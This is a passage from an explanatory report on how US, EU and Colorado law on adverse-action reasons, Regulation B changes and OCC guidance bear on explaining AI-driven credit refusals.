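An attribution can't satisfy Article 86 on its own, because it doesn't describe the model's role in the procedure. The lender also has to record what the model recommended and what the loan officer did with it. Keeping this record is easier when each part of the system has a separate job, as in the design that copies facts into a form.

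### What US law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific written reasons for refusing credit. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons and must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low, or tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

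These rules make an attribution more directly useful than a counterfactual, but they restrict which attribution to use. Conditional Shapley values could lead the lender to report a factor it didn't score, so interventional values are safer. A language model's written reasons carry the same risk, as the sentence about changing jobs showed.

The circular also concluded that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew the circular and dozens of other guidance documents in a Federal Register notice (2025). It also announced that it would reduce enforcement. But the withdrawal didn't change the act or the regulation, so using a model that can't yield accurate reasons is still a legal risk.

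Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others, even without intent. Lenders therefore have less reason under this regulation to look for inputs that act as proxies for race or sex. Two civil rights and community groups sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

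Bank examiners may also ask about explainability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes guidance that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, issued in November. The regulator uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The guidance lists explainability among the factors a bank could use to judge a system's risk, but it sets no binding standard. The watchdog group Better Markets objects that the guidance ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

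Colorado has stricter rules. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover companies that manage existing loans or collect debts.

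This law is easier to comply with when a model has few inputs. The lender could show an applicant three numbers on one line, and correcting one would be quick. With the language model, the data would include the whole letter. After any correction, the lender would have to run the model again and retest the reasons for refusal.
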